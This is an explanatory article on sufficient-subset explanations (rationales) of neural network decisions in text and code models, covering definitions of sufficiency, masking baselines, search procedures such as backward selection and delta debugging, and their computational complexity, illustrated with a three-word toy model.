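# Explaining a neural network's decision by a sufficient part of its input: whether it can be faithful, in text and code models

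## Explaining a prediction by part of its input

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which are learned from examples. Someone can read every parameter and still have no idea why the network labelled a particular film review positive or a particular program unsafe. Researchers have therefore developed methods for finding a small part of the input, such as a few words of the review, that is enough on its own to produce the same decision. This part is called a subset explanation or, usually in language research, a rationale.

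The reasons for wanting explanations are practical. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, retells a well-known case in which neural networks beat older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. In the patient records, those with a history of asthma had died less often, because they were at higher risk and doctors gave them faster and closer attention. A network that learned this pattern would label asthmatics as low risk. Testing its accuracy on similar records would not expose the fault, but an explanation that gave "asthma" as the grounds for "low risk" would.

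### Features, scores and masks

Features are the parts we divide an input into, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In program code, a token is something like a name, an operator or a bracket. An input x with p features is a list x₁, …, x_p, and the model assigns it a score f(x), often the probability of a class.

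*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) turns a model's score f(x) into a decision with a threshold τ, so that the model decides for the class when f(x) ≥ τ. In the experiments, τ was 0.85 for a network that predicted a beer's aroma rating from a review and 0.7 for one that recognised handwritten digits. A few features that raise the score to 0.75 are therefore enough for the decision at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.85. When a model chooses among many outputs, such as possible next words in a sentence, the decision is normally the output with the highest score.

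To test whether a subset of the features is enough, one has to run the model without the other features, but most networks can't take an input with features missing. Masking solves this by putting something else in their place. Carter and colleagues replace each missing feature with its average value over the data. They also considered zeros, a common choice, but found that zeros shifted the predictions more than averages did. This suggests that zeros are a worse replacement, since the replacement is meant to carry no information. Camburu distinguishes occlusion, which replaces the feature with a neutral value, from omission, which deletes the feature and works only for models that accept inputs of varying length. Either method may produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data, and it is then unclear how much the model's output means.

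### A subset is not a ranking

Many popular methods give every feature a weight instead of selecting a subset. If a model predicts 4 stars for "The movie was very good", a weighting might assign 3 to "good" and 1 to "very", while a subset explanation would consist of those two words. In most weighting methods, the weights are supposed to add up to the model's output on the actual input minus its output on an input that carries no information.

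A sufficient subset and a list of weights can both correctly describe the same model on the same sentence and still disagree about which words belong in the explanation. Camburu gives a small example, an imaginary sentiment model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good"; failing that, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. On "The movie was good, it was actually nice" it returns 0.7, and the smallest subset that gives 0.7 is "nice" alone. Shapley values, a weighting from game theory, average how much a feature changes the score when it is added to each possible combination of the others. "Nice" raises the score by 0.7 when "good" is absent and by 0.1 when "good" is present, so its weight is 0.4. "Good" raises it by 0.6 without "nice" and by nothing with it, so its weight is 0.3, even though the model did not use its rule for "good" on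 this sentence. Camburu does not treat this as a mistake, because "good" is the model's fallback and some users will want to know about fallbacks.

The gap also appears in trained networks. Carter and colleagues ranked words by several weighting methods, took as many of the top words as their own subsets contained, and ran the network on those alone. The score often fell far below the threshold. When they added words in ranked order until the score reached the threshold, the selections grew significantly larger and included many more unimportant words. One likely reason is that a weight describes one feature at a time, whereas sufficiency depends on how the chosen features work together without the rest.

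A large weight can also make a feature look sufficient when it is not. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a credit-scoring example in which a user could conclude from one feature's contribution that it guarantees a favourable output by itself, although small changes in either of two other features can reverse the result.

### From extracted rationales to delta debugging

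One can obtain a subset explanation by building a model that must produce one, or by taking a trained model and searching its input. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) takes the first approach. A generator picks words from the text, and an encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. The two train together to minimise the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty for each word selected and a penalty for each break in the selection, so the selected words tend to form phrases. Training does not require anyone to mark the right words in advance. For a five-star rating of a beer's appearance, the rationale was the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

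About 96% of the words the model selected to explain appearance ratings were in sentences that human annotators had labeled as about appearance. The figure was 81% for an attention-based network, which weights words by learned relevance, and 38% for an older kind of classifier. These percentages measure agreement with the annotators, not with what the network computed.

Carter and colleagues applied the idea post hoc, to models that are already trained and are left unchanged. Their sufficient input subset is a set of features that keeps the score at or above τ while everything else is masked, and they look for sets from which no feature can be removed without the score falling below τ. The method only requires running the model on altered inputs, so it applies equally to networks that read text, DNA sequences or images of digits. Camburu notes that an explanation module trained together with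 the predictor influences what the predictor learns, which can reduce accuracy, though in some cases it has helped. If the loss is large, an ordinary model with a post-hoc method may be preferable.

Software engineers had long worked on a problem that looks similar. In July 1999, the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports and asked for volunteers to reduce each one to the part that triggered the fault. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work with a procedure called delta debugging. It removes a chunk of the input, tests whether the program still fails, and keeps the smaller version if it does. When removing larger chunks no longer preserves the failure, it tries smaller ones. In one case it reduced 896 lines of a web page to the single line that crashed the browser, and in another it reduced 95 user actions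 to 3. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, extended the procedure to also isolate the difference between an input that fails and one that passes.

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to neural networks in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They replaced the browser with a prediction model, and the test "still crashes" with "gives the same prediction". Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) did the same with other models of source code in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, and found that they could often delete 90% or more of a program without changing the prediction.

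An engineer fixing a browser can use any small page that crashes it, but someone asking why a network made a particular prediction wants to know what that prediction was based on. A shortened input might keep the same output for reasons that mattered little in the original.

Researchers continue to develop both self-explaining models and post-hoc methods. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to output its prediction and mark the few features that suffice for it. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied delta debugging, a post-hoc method, to the worked examples that users put into the prompts of large language models. Across six models, they could remove 65% of the characters on average while the logical content of the output stayed the same.

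### The tasks

Much of the evidence comes from a few tasks. In sentiment classification, a model predicts how favourable a review is from its text. The beer reviews above come from a collection of about 1.5 million, whose writers rated aspects such as look and smell separately. In next-word prediction, the basic training task of large language models, a model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. Each predicted word needs its own explanation. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, give the example of a news sentence in which the Supreme Court rejects a challenge to the "constitutionality" of the death penalty. The words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" were enough for the language model GPT-2 to predict "constitutionality", and "on Tuesday" was not needed. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered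 Explanations for LLMs* (2025) applies the same kind of search to models that complete code, where the tokens that explained an "else" included "if", "self" and an equals sign.

The remaining tasks concern source code. In method naming, a model reads the body of a method (a named block of code) and predicts the method's name. Rabin and colleagues use a method from an Android app, correctly named "onCreate", whose body contains a call to another method called "onCreate".

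In the misused-variable task, a model must find a place where the programmer wrote one variable and meant another. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) defined the task in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* and found such a bug in the open-source project RavenDB, where a test checked the variable "clazz" twice when the second check should have been on "first". The code compiles, which is why ordinary checking tools miss the bug.

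A vulnerability detection model decides whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. One of Suneja and colleagues' small example programs reserves 69 places in memory and then writes to position 78.

### A three-word model

Real networks are too large for anyone to check an explanation against the whole computation by hand, but the following toy model is small enough. It classifies reviews with exactly three word slots, and each slot adds a fixed amount to a running total z.

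| What the slot holds | Amount added to z |
|---|---|
| "excellent" | +3 |
| "superb" | +3 |
| "dull" | −1 |
| the worst possible word | −4 |
| a mask | 0 |

The model also has a bias of −1, a constant that enters the total whatever the review contains. So z is −1 plus the three slot amounts. The model turns z into a probability that the review is positive by the formula

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

and its decision is "positive" when this probability is above 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above 0. The worst possible word does not occur in the example below. It sets a limit on how far the total can fall if someone fills a slot with a different word instead of masking it. In form the toy is a bare version of the neural additive models that Bassan and colleagues study, which also add a constant to one term per feature, except that there a small neural network computes each term.

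For the review "excellent superb dull", the total is −1 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 4, the probability is 0.982, and the decision is "positive". With all three words masked, only the bias remains, so the total is −1, the probability is 0.269, and the decision is "negative". With only "superb" and "dull" masked, the total is 2, the probability is 0.881, and the decision is still "positive".

Carter and colleagues describe their method as fully faithful to the underlying model, and by their reasoning "excellent" is a justification for the decision. Faithfulness here means how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with this input. Rabin and colleagues are more cautious about their own result. They removed every trace of Android from the "onCreate" method except the one telling call, and concluded that the model did not need the other cues, but left open whether it had used them. In the toy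 model, where the whole computation is visible, "superb" added exactly as much to the total as "excellent" did. The word "excellent" alone also yields "positive", but that may not be why the model classified the whole review as positive.

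## What it means for part of an input to be sufficient

The toy model called a review positive from "excellent" alone, with masks in the other two slots. If the worst possible word fills those slots instead, it calls the review negative, even though "excellent" is still there. So whether a subset is sufficient depends on what fills the rest of the input. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they treat the rest: some set it to a fixed value, some let it take every value, and some fill it at random.

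Let d(x) be the model's decision on the input x, and let S be the subset of features. Let (x_S; v) be the input that takes the values of the features in S from x and the values of all other features from some other input v.

### Baseline sufficiency

A subset S is baseline sufficient if

d(x_S; b) = d(x),

where b is one fixed input, the baseline, that stands for "no information". In the toy model b is a row of three masks, and "excellent" (z = 2, probability 0.881) is baseline sufficient. So is "superb". The sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues are of this kind, with the average input as the baseline.

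The baseline also determines which decisions have an explanation. The toy model's decision on three masks is "negative", so the empty subset is sufficient for any negative review. Carter and colleagues' method returns no subset in such cases. They reason that the model would reach this default decision for a vast number of inputs, so it is hard to say which aspect of the present input is responsible. That is fair, but it doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know why the model marked a review as negative.

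### Robust sufficiency

A subset S is robustly sufficient if

d(x_S; v) = d(x) for every v in V,

where V is a stated set of alternatives. In the strictest version V contains every possible input. "Excellent" then fails, because the total can fall to −1 + 3 − 4 − 4 = −6, a probability of 0.002. "Excellent" together with "superb" passes: the worst third word leaves the total at −1 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 1, a probability of 0.731. Any review with those two words in those two slots is positive, whatever the third word is. Trying out examples can't establish a claim about every value, so in a real network it takes a proof.

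This strict version has several formal names. In logic, a set of facts that guarantees a conclusion is an implicant, and it is a prime implicant if no smaller part of it also guarantees the conclusion. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) builds explanations of predictions on this idea. Abduction is reasoning from an observation, here the model's prediction, back to facts that would explain it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) describes an abductive explanation as an answer to a "Why?" question: the prediction stays the same as long as these feature values do. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) gives "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for an abductive explanation.

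The names alone don't show whether the subset has to be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset inside it is sufficient. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* includes minimality in the definition, while *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses a separate term, "weak" abductive explanation, for a sufficient subset that may not be minimal. Bassan, Eliav and Gur also use "sufficient reason" for baseline and probabilistic sufficiency.

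If the rest of the input can take any value, many of the resulting inputs are absurd. A common alternative limits V to inputs within a distance ε of the original, so that ‖v − x‖ ≤ ε. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call this more feasible in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. This limit suits numerical features such as pixel brightness.

A small ε can produce odd explanations. In the toy model, we can treat the three slot amounts as features and let each free one move by at most ε. The original total is 4. With ε = 1, the total can't fall below 1, so the decision holds with nothing fixed and the empty subset is sufficient. With ε = 1.5, the total can fall to −0.5 if all three amounts move, but fixing any one of them keeps it at 1 or above. "Dull" alone is then a sufficient subset for the decision "positive", although "dull" counted against that decision. When ε is small, fixing the features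 in a robust subset is enough to preserve the decision, but those features need not be evidence for it.

### Probabilistic sufficiency

A subset S is probabilistically sufficient at level δ if

Pr[d(x_S; v) = d(x)] ≥ δ,

where v is drawn at random from a stated distribution. (Some papers, including *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, write the bound as 1 − δ, so a small δ there is a strong guarantee.) Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a bank customer who asks why the bank refused a loan. An explanation at level 0.95 is a few features of the application such that 95% of applicants who share them would also be refused.

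Suppose that each free slot in the toy model adds 3, 0 or −4 with equal chance. With "excellent" fixed, the total is 2 plus two random amounts, which have nine equally likely combinations. The total is above zero in all but three of them: the two in which one slot adds 0 and the other −4, and the one in which both add −4. The probability of a total above zero is therefore 6/9, or about 0.67, so "excellent" is sufficient at δ = 0.6 but not at δ = 0.7.

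*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) distinguishes this quantity, the same-decision probability, from the expected prediction, which averages the model's probabilities over the random fillings instead of counting decisions. For "excellent", the same-decision probability is 0.667 and the expected prediction is 0.619. The two can rank subsets differently because a filling that gives a probability of 0.51 counts as 1 in the same-decision probability and as 0.51 in the expected prediction.

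The table gives the result for each choice of words to keep. "Superb" behaves exactly like "excellent".

| Words kept | Rest masked | Worst possible rest | Random fillings that give "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | z = −1, negative | z = −13, negative | 10 of 27 |
| "dull" | z = −2, negative | z = −10, negative | 3 of 9 |
| "excellent" | z = 2, positive | z = −6, negative | 6 of 9 |
| "excellent", "dull" | z = 1, positive | z = −3, negative | 2 of 3 |
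| "excellent", "superb" | z = 5, positive | z = 1, positive | 3 of 3 |
| all three | z = 4, positive | z = 4, positive | 1 of 1 |

Adding features to a robustly sufficient subset keeps it sufficient, because fixing another feature only removes alternatives. This isn't true for the other two definitions. Keeping "dull" lowers the share of positive fillings from 10 in 27 to 9 in 27. With masks and a threshold of 0.85, "excellent" passes at 0.881, but "excellent" with "dull" fails at 0.731. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, identify this lack of monotonicity as a reason why probabilistic explanations are hard to compute. It also means that a reader can't assume a sufficient phrase stays sufficient when more of the sentence is restored.

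### What to put in place of the missing features

Both baseline and probabilistic sufficiency require something to replace the missing features. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that this choice defines the counterfactual, the alternative input that a method compares with the real one. For text, researchers have deleted words, inserted a special token, averaged the model's predictions over possible replacement words, and made the network's attention skip the position. They have also replaced a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, with zeros. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found a similar variety across 26 explanation methods, including blurring for images and training a separate model for each subset of features.

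Zero is often a real value rather than a sign that nothing is there, so using zeros as the stand-in can hide cases where a feature's absence is part of the reason for a decision. One of Subercaseaux and colleagues' small models has five yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and it answers "yes" when the weighted sum is at least 5. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) the sum is 6. With zeros as the stand-in, the first feature alone is sufficient, and the third can never matter because masking it leaves it at 0. If the free features are instead 0 or 1 at random, the first feature alone preserves the decision only half the time. Fixing the third feature at 0 as well raises that to 7/8, because a 1 there lowers the sum by 3.

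Anyone who replaces part of an input with an average value assumes that the average carries no information. Carter and colleagues tested this on beer reviews. They picked a random word in a random review, replaced or deleted it, and recorded how far the predicted aroma rating moved on a scale from 0 to 1, repeating this 10,000 times. Replacing the word with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary moved the prediction by −0.0007 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Replacing it with a random word, drawn according to how often words occur, gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.018. Deleting the word, replacing it with zeros, or replacing it with the token that pads short texts to full length moved the prediction more. Carter and colleagues preferred the average to sampling because it gives the same result every time and takes less computation.

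Carter and colleagues replaced one word at a time, but a test of sufficiency replaces nearly all of them, and a replacement that is harmless once may do damage when repeated two hundred times. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found such a failure in a recent model that reads text together with images. When they replaced every token of a randomly chosen passage with the same average embedding, the model's log-probability for its own answer fell by 1.70 per token, regardless of the passage, which makes each token of the answer about five and a half times less likely. With blank tokens the fall was 0.03. They concluded that the larger fall reflected damage done by the replacement, not the role of the passage. The two replacements gave similar results for audio and video, so Carter and colleagues' finding is best read as applying to single words in their network.

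Using a mask token as the baseline assumes that the model has learned to read it as "unknown". Bassan, Eliav and Gur consider it a natural baseline for language models that were first trained to guess masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same case for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. It adds that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it and include most large language models, are not trained with such a token, so zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses mask tokens with large language models and describes them as a clean baseline free of out-of-distribution artifacts. This description is hard to accept for any model that never learned what the token means.

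Sampling avoids artificial values but requires a choice of distribution. Sampling from the marginal distribution draws each missing feature according to its overall frequency, ignoring the kept features. This assumes that strange combinations, such as "excellent" next to "undrinkable", do no harm. Sampling from the conditional distribution draws only values that tend to occur alongside the kept features. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional sampling is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

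The choice can change whether a part counts as sufficient. Suppose that people who write "excellent" mostly also write other praise, so that when the word appears, each free slot independently adds 3 half the time, 0 a third of the time and −4 a sixth of the time. "Excellent" now preserves the decision in 31 of 36 cases, or 86%, up from 67%, even though the model is the same. In an extreme case, a word that adds nothing to the total but only ever appears with "excellent" and "superb" would count as fully sufficient. Conditional sampling is a good way to learn what someone who knows both the data and the model can infer from a feature, but it is a risky way to find out what the network relied on, because it can credit a word that has no effect on the network's output.

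### Word order and syntax

Deleting words also moves the remaining ones. If every word except "not" and "good" is deleted from the review "I did not expect much but it was good", the model's input becomes "not good", a phrase the review doesn't contain. Replacing the other words with placeholders instead keeps the two words six positions apart. For models that generate text, *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that dropping words from a prompt often breaks its grammar and makes the output erratic. One version of its method uses another language model, GPT-4o mini, to choose a neutral replacement that fits the sentence. This keeps the grammar but assumes that a word that is neutral for one model is also neutral for the other.

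Placeholders keep the rest of the input in position only if its tokens stay the same. Many language models use a byte-pair tokenizer, which joins frequent sequences of characters into single tokens, so changing one character can split a long token into several short ones. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured this in DNABERT-2, a model that reads DNA. A stretch of 512 DNA letters took 111.5 tokens on average. Replacing 20 of the letters with "N", the usual sign for an unknown letter, raised the average to 142.3, and replacing 300 raised it to 445.9. The model's response therefore reflects both the loss of the 20 letters and the change in how the surrounding letters are split into tokens.

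Deleting one token from source code can make it invalid, as when "if (i < n)" loses its "<" and no longer parses. Replacing the token with a mask token keeps the other tokens in position, but the mask isn't part of any programming language, so a model that works from a program's syntax tree can't take the result as input. An average embedding doesn't correspond to any code, because no token is halfway between a bracket and a variable name.

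Replacing a number with another number, or a name with another name, preserves the syntax but changes what the program does. The small program from Suneja and colleagues reserves 69 places in memory and writes to position 78. Replacing 78 with 12 makes the program safe, so a correct vulnerability detector must change its decision. If the numbers may vary, any sufficient subset for a correct detector must therefore contain both 69 and 78. Masking the 78 instead leaves a program that is neither safe nor unsafe, so there is no correct answer to compare with the detector's output.

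### Why the subset has to be small

The whole input is sufficient under every one of these definitions, because if S contains all the features, nothing is left to mask or vary and the model repeats its decision. But explaining a decision by citing an entire review, for example, is uninformative. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that the whole input is sufficient for any model and any input, so a network trained only to predict well and mark a sufficient subset would tend to mark too much. They add a penalty for the subset's size. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that more than nine features are probably too many for a person to use. Many researchers therefore look for the minimum subset, which is the smallest sufficient subset anywhere in the input, though it is computationally hard to find for neural networks.

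Keeping the subset small removes evidence that contributed to the decision but was not needed, such as "superb" in the toy review. It also removes evidence against the decision. Carter and colleagues show that for models of the toy's additive form, their method never selects a feature that counts against the decision. In the beer reviews, too, the first words the method discarded were generally those that counted against the prediction. Someone who reads only the subset therefore can't tell whether the decision was close.

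A small subset also tends to score just above the threshold, because the search discards whatever it can. For one handwritten 9, Carter and colleagues' subset gave a probability of 0.704 where the threshold was 0.7. A smaller subset also leaves more of the input to be filled with stand-ins. In the aroma reviews, the median subset was 3.9% of the text, so the network typically made its decision on an input that was about 96% average embedding. Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn that searching for the smallest subset can worsen the errors that such unfamiliar inputs cause, and can produce subsets that are not sufficient at all.

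Researchers also turn to weaker definitions to get smaller subsets. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 features, each either 0 or 1. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model answers "yes" when the weighted sum reaches 1,250. For an input in which every feature is 1, a robustly sufficient subset needs 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if the other features are each set to 0 or 1 with equal chance, fixing only the first preserves the answer with a probability of at least 0.999999.

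An explanation with one feature is far easier to read than one with 251, but its near-certainty depends on setting the other features by coin flips. If each of the other features were 1 only a fifth of the time, they would add about 200 on average, short of the 250 the model needs, and the first feature alone would almost never be enough.

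## How small sufficient subsets are found, and why there are several

A review of 200 words has about 10^60 subsets, too many to try them all and find the smallest sufficient one. Researchers instead use search procedures that run the model far fewer times and find a small subset, which may not be the smallest. Backward selection masks features one at a time, greedy addition restores them one at a time, and delta debugging removes them in chunks. All three check whether a subset is sufficient by masking or deleting everything else and running the model once.

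### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues start with the whole input. They try masking each feature in turn, permanently mask the one whose removal leaves the highest score, and repeat until every feature is masked. They then restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold τ. The restored features are the first sufficient subset. To look for another, they exclude those features and run the same search on the rest. They stop when the score from all the remaining features together is below τ.

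In the toy review "excellent superb dull", with a threshold of 0.5, masking "dull" raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.993, while masking either of the other words lowers it to 0.731, so the search masks "dull" first. "Excellent" and "superb" are now tied. If the search masks "superb" next, "excellent" is the last word left, and since it reaches 0.881 alone, it is the first subset. The second search starts from "superb" and "dull" and returns "superb". "Dull" alone gives only 0.119, so the procedure ends with two one-word subsets.

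One full sweep over n features takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 runs of the model, or 20,100 for a review of 200 words. Each further subset needs another sweep over the remaining features. A graphics processor can run all the candidates in a round together, which reduces the wait to about 200 batched runs.

The result is always 1-minimal, meaning that no single feature can be dropped without the score falling below τ. The subset is the smallest one on the search path that reaches τ. The next step masked its least important feature and took the score below τ, so masking any other feature in the subset would have done so too.

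### Greedy addition

Vafa and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start with no words, add the one that makes the model's actual prediction most probable, and repeat until that prediction is the model's top choice. In their illustration, the model has to predict "bark" and the search has already picked "dogs". The probability of "bark" is 0.41 if "loud" is added, 0.13 if "hungry" is, 0.04 if "the" is and 0.03 if "and" is, so the search adds "loud" next.

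The procedure is fast when the subset is small. Ten words precede "constitutionality" in the Supreme Court sentence, and the search picked four of them. If each word is one token, this takes 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 runs, compared with 55 for a sweep of backward selection. Each run is also fast because its input is short. Vafa and colleagues calculate that for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the computation needed for the whole search grows no faster than that for one run on the full text, as long as the subset is no larger than about the cube root of the text's length. For 1,000 tokens, that is a subset of about 10. The search relies on the model's predictions from fragments of a few words, so they first fine-tuned their models on incomplete texts.

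The search always ends, because the full text produces the model's prediction. It always finds a sufficient subset, but that subset may not be 1-minimal. Suppose "not" and "bad" are sufficient together but have little effect separately. The search may first add a third word that helps a little by itself, then add "not" and "bad", and keep the third word even though it is no longer necessary. Carter and colleagues chose backward selection partly for this reason, since it evaluates each feature while all the other remaining features are present.

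### Delta debugging

Delta debugging splits the input into two chunks and tests each alone. If a chunk is sufficient, the search continues inside it. If neither is, it splits the input into smaller chunks and tests each chunk and its complement (everything except that chunk). It stops when the chunks are single elements and removing any one of them changes the outcome.

Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, gives an example with eight elements where a program fails only if elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present. No half or quarter of the elements reproduces the failure. Removing elements 3 and 4 preserves it, so the search leaves them out, and then removes 5 and 6 for the same reason. It then tries single elements, removes element 2, and can remove nothing else. This takes 19 different tests, whereas testing every subset would take 256.

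The procedure needs n² + 3n tests in the worst case. In the best case, where one element causes the failure and every input containing it fails, the procedure is a binary search and needs at most 2 log₂ n tests. The table compares the three procedures for a review of 200 words.

| Procedure | Runs of the model | For 200 words | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | n(n + 1)/2 for the first subset | 20,100 | sufficient and 1-minimal |
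| Greedy addition | at most n for each word added | 1,572 for a subset of 8 | sufficient |
| Delta debugging | from 2 log₂ n to n² + 3n | from about 15 to 40,600 | sufficient and 1-minimal |

The search preserves only what the test checks. Zeller fed random characters to a Unix program that formats documents and reduced a 1,000-character input that made it crash. When the test was only whether the program crashed, the search left two or three characters, which triggered a different crash from the original. When the program also had to crash at the same place, through the same chain of function calls, the search left more than 50. Testing whether a network gives the same label is like the first test, because it doesn't compare how the network computed the label.

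### Monotonicity

As the toy model showed, adding a feature to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. When this never happens, sufficiency is monotone, and a 1-minimal subset is also minimal. If a 1-minimal subset contained a smaller sufficient one, we could add all but one of the missing features to the smaller subset and it would stay sufficient. The larger subset would then be sufficient without that one feature, so it would not be 1-minimal.

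*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists three assumptions behind delta debugging: monotonicity, unambiguity (roughly, that there is only one cause to find), and consistency (that every test has a clear result). If all three hold, one can always find the smallest input that fails, but in practice users settle for 1-minimality.

Neural networks violate monotonicity. For the handwritten 9 mentioned earlier, the score from Carter and colleagues' network fell below the threshold as the search masked pixels, then later rose above it again. Stopping at the first drop would have given a much larger subset than the one they found further on, so they always mask everything before restoring any features. In an example from Suneja and colleagues, a vulnerability detector flagged an unsafe four-line program but not the same program with a harmless line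 added. In the beer reviews, by contrast, the score fell steadily as the search masked the last critical words.

Even a full sweep can miss a smaller subset. Suppose that a sentiment model gives these probabilities for parts of the review "fine, not bad", and that the threshold is 0.5:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "fine", "not", "bad" | 0.80 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.45 |
| "fine", "bad" | 0.30 |
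| "fine", "not" | 0.20 |
| "fine" | 0.70 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |

Backward selection masks "fine" first, because that leaves the highest score, 0.45. After that it scores only subsets without "fine", and none of them reaches 0.5, so it has to restore all three words. The result is 1-minimal, since dropping any one word takes the score below 0.5, but "fine" alone would have been enough. Greedy addition picks "fine" in its first round and stops, and delta debugging also finds it. Someone who saw only the result of backward selection might conclude that the model needs the negation to reach its decision, but the extra words are there only because of the order in which the search masked the words.

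Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that under probabilistic sufficiency, removing features greedily doesn't always end at a minimal subset. Robust sufficiency is monotone, so a single pass that drops each feature whose removal leaves the rest sufficient is guaranteed to end at one. This takes only n tests for n features, but each test requires proving whether the decision stays the same under every possible filling of the missing features.

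### How hard it is to find the smallest subset

A minimal sufficient subset may not be the smallest one, and better search procedures are unlikely to find the smallest one in general. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study the problem of deciding whether a given model and input of zeros and ones have a robustly sufficient subset with at most k features, for a given number k.

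A computer can answer this in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size for a perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. For decision trees, which many people consider easy to interpret, the problem is already NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

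For neural networks with several layers, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists strongly believe to be harder than NP. The difficulty comes from having to search for a subset and, within that search, establish that every filling of the rest preserves the decision. Even checking one proposed subset is hard (coNP-complete). A single filling that changes the decision refutes it, but there is no known fast way to confirm that no such filling exists.

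Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a subset sufficient at level δ if the decision survives with probability at least δ when coin flips set the other features to 0 or 1. For δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether such a subset of at most a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains all of Σ₂ᵖ and is probably larger. The NP part comes from the number of subsets to consider, and the PP part from checking whether a single subset preserves the decision in a large enough share of all the fillings.

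In practice, one can usually check a subset by drawing random fillings and counting how many preserve the decision. This fails only when the true share is very close to δ. But Wäldchen and colleagues show that finding a small subset remains hard even if one ignores these borderline cases. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning the whole input already achieves a factor of d, so this rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

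Carter and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues, and most work on text use neither of these versions but baseline sufficiency. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the minimum is NP-complete there too, and that guaranteeing a good approximation is also intractable. For neural networks, the results are:

| Kind of sufficiency | Checking one subset | Finding the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one run of the model | NP-complete |
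| Robust | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Probabilistic | PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

These results concern the worst case over all networks and inputs. A sentence of 20 words has about a million subsets, and a computer can try them all if a fixed mask replaces the omitted words. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that the results don't directly determine how long heuristic methods take. But for inputs of ordinary length, the results mean that a claim to have found the smallest subset needs its own proof. Without one, it is safer to assume that a smaller subset may exist.

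### One decision, several subsets

The toy review has two sufficient subsets of one word each. This is overdetermination, in which several separate parts of an input would each be enough for the decision. Carter and colleagues describe two kinds of function that show when to expect it.

Suppose that one part of a model gives 0.95 when a review contains both "creme" and "brulee", and another gives 0.90 when it contains both "smells" and "amazing". Each part gives a low score if either of its words is missing, and the threshold is 0.85. If the model's output is the maximum of the two scores, it behaves like a logical OR, and backward selection returns "creme brulee" and "smells amazing" as separate subsets. The score on the full review is then 0.95 and comes entirely from "creme brulee", but "smells amazing" would keep it at 0.90 if "creme brulee" were removed. If the output is the minimum,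 the model behaves like a logical AND, and backward selection returns one subset of all four words.

Whether a model looks like an OR or an AND can also depend on the definition of sufficiency. In the toy model, either "excellent" or "superb" is enough for baseline sufficiency, but robust sufficiency requires both.

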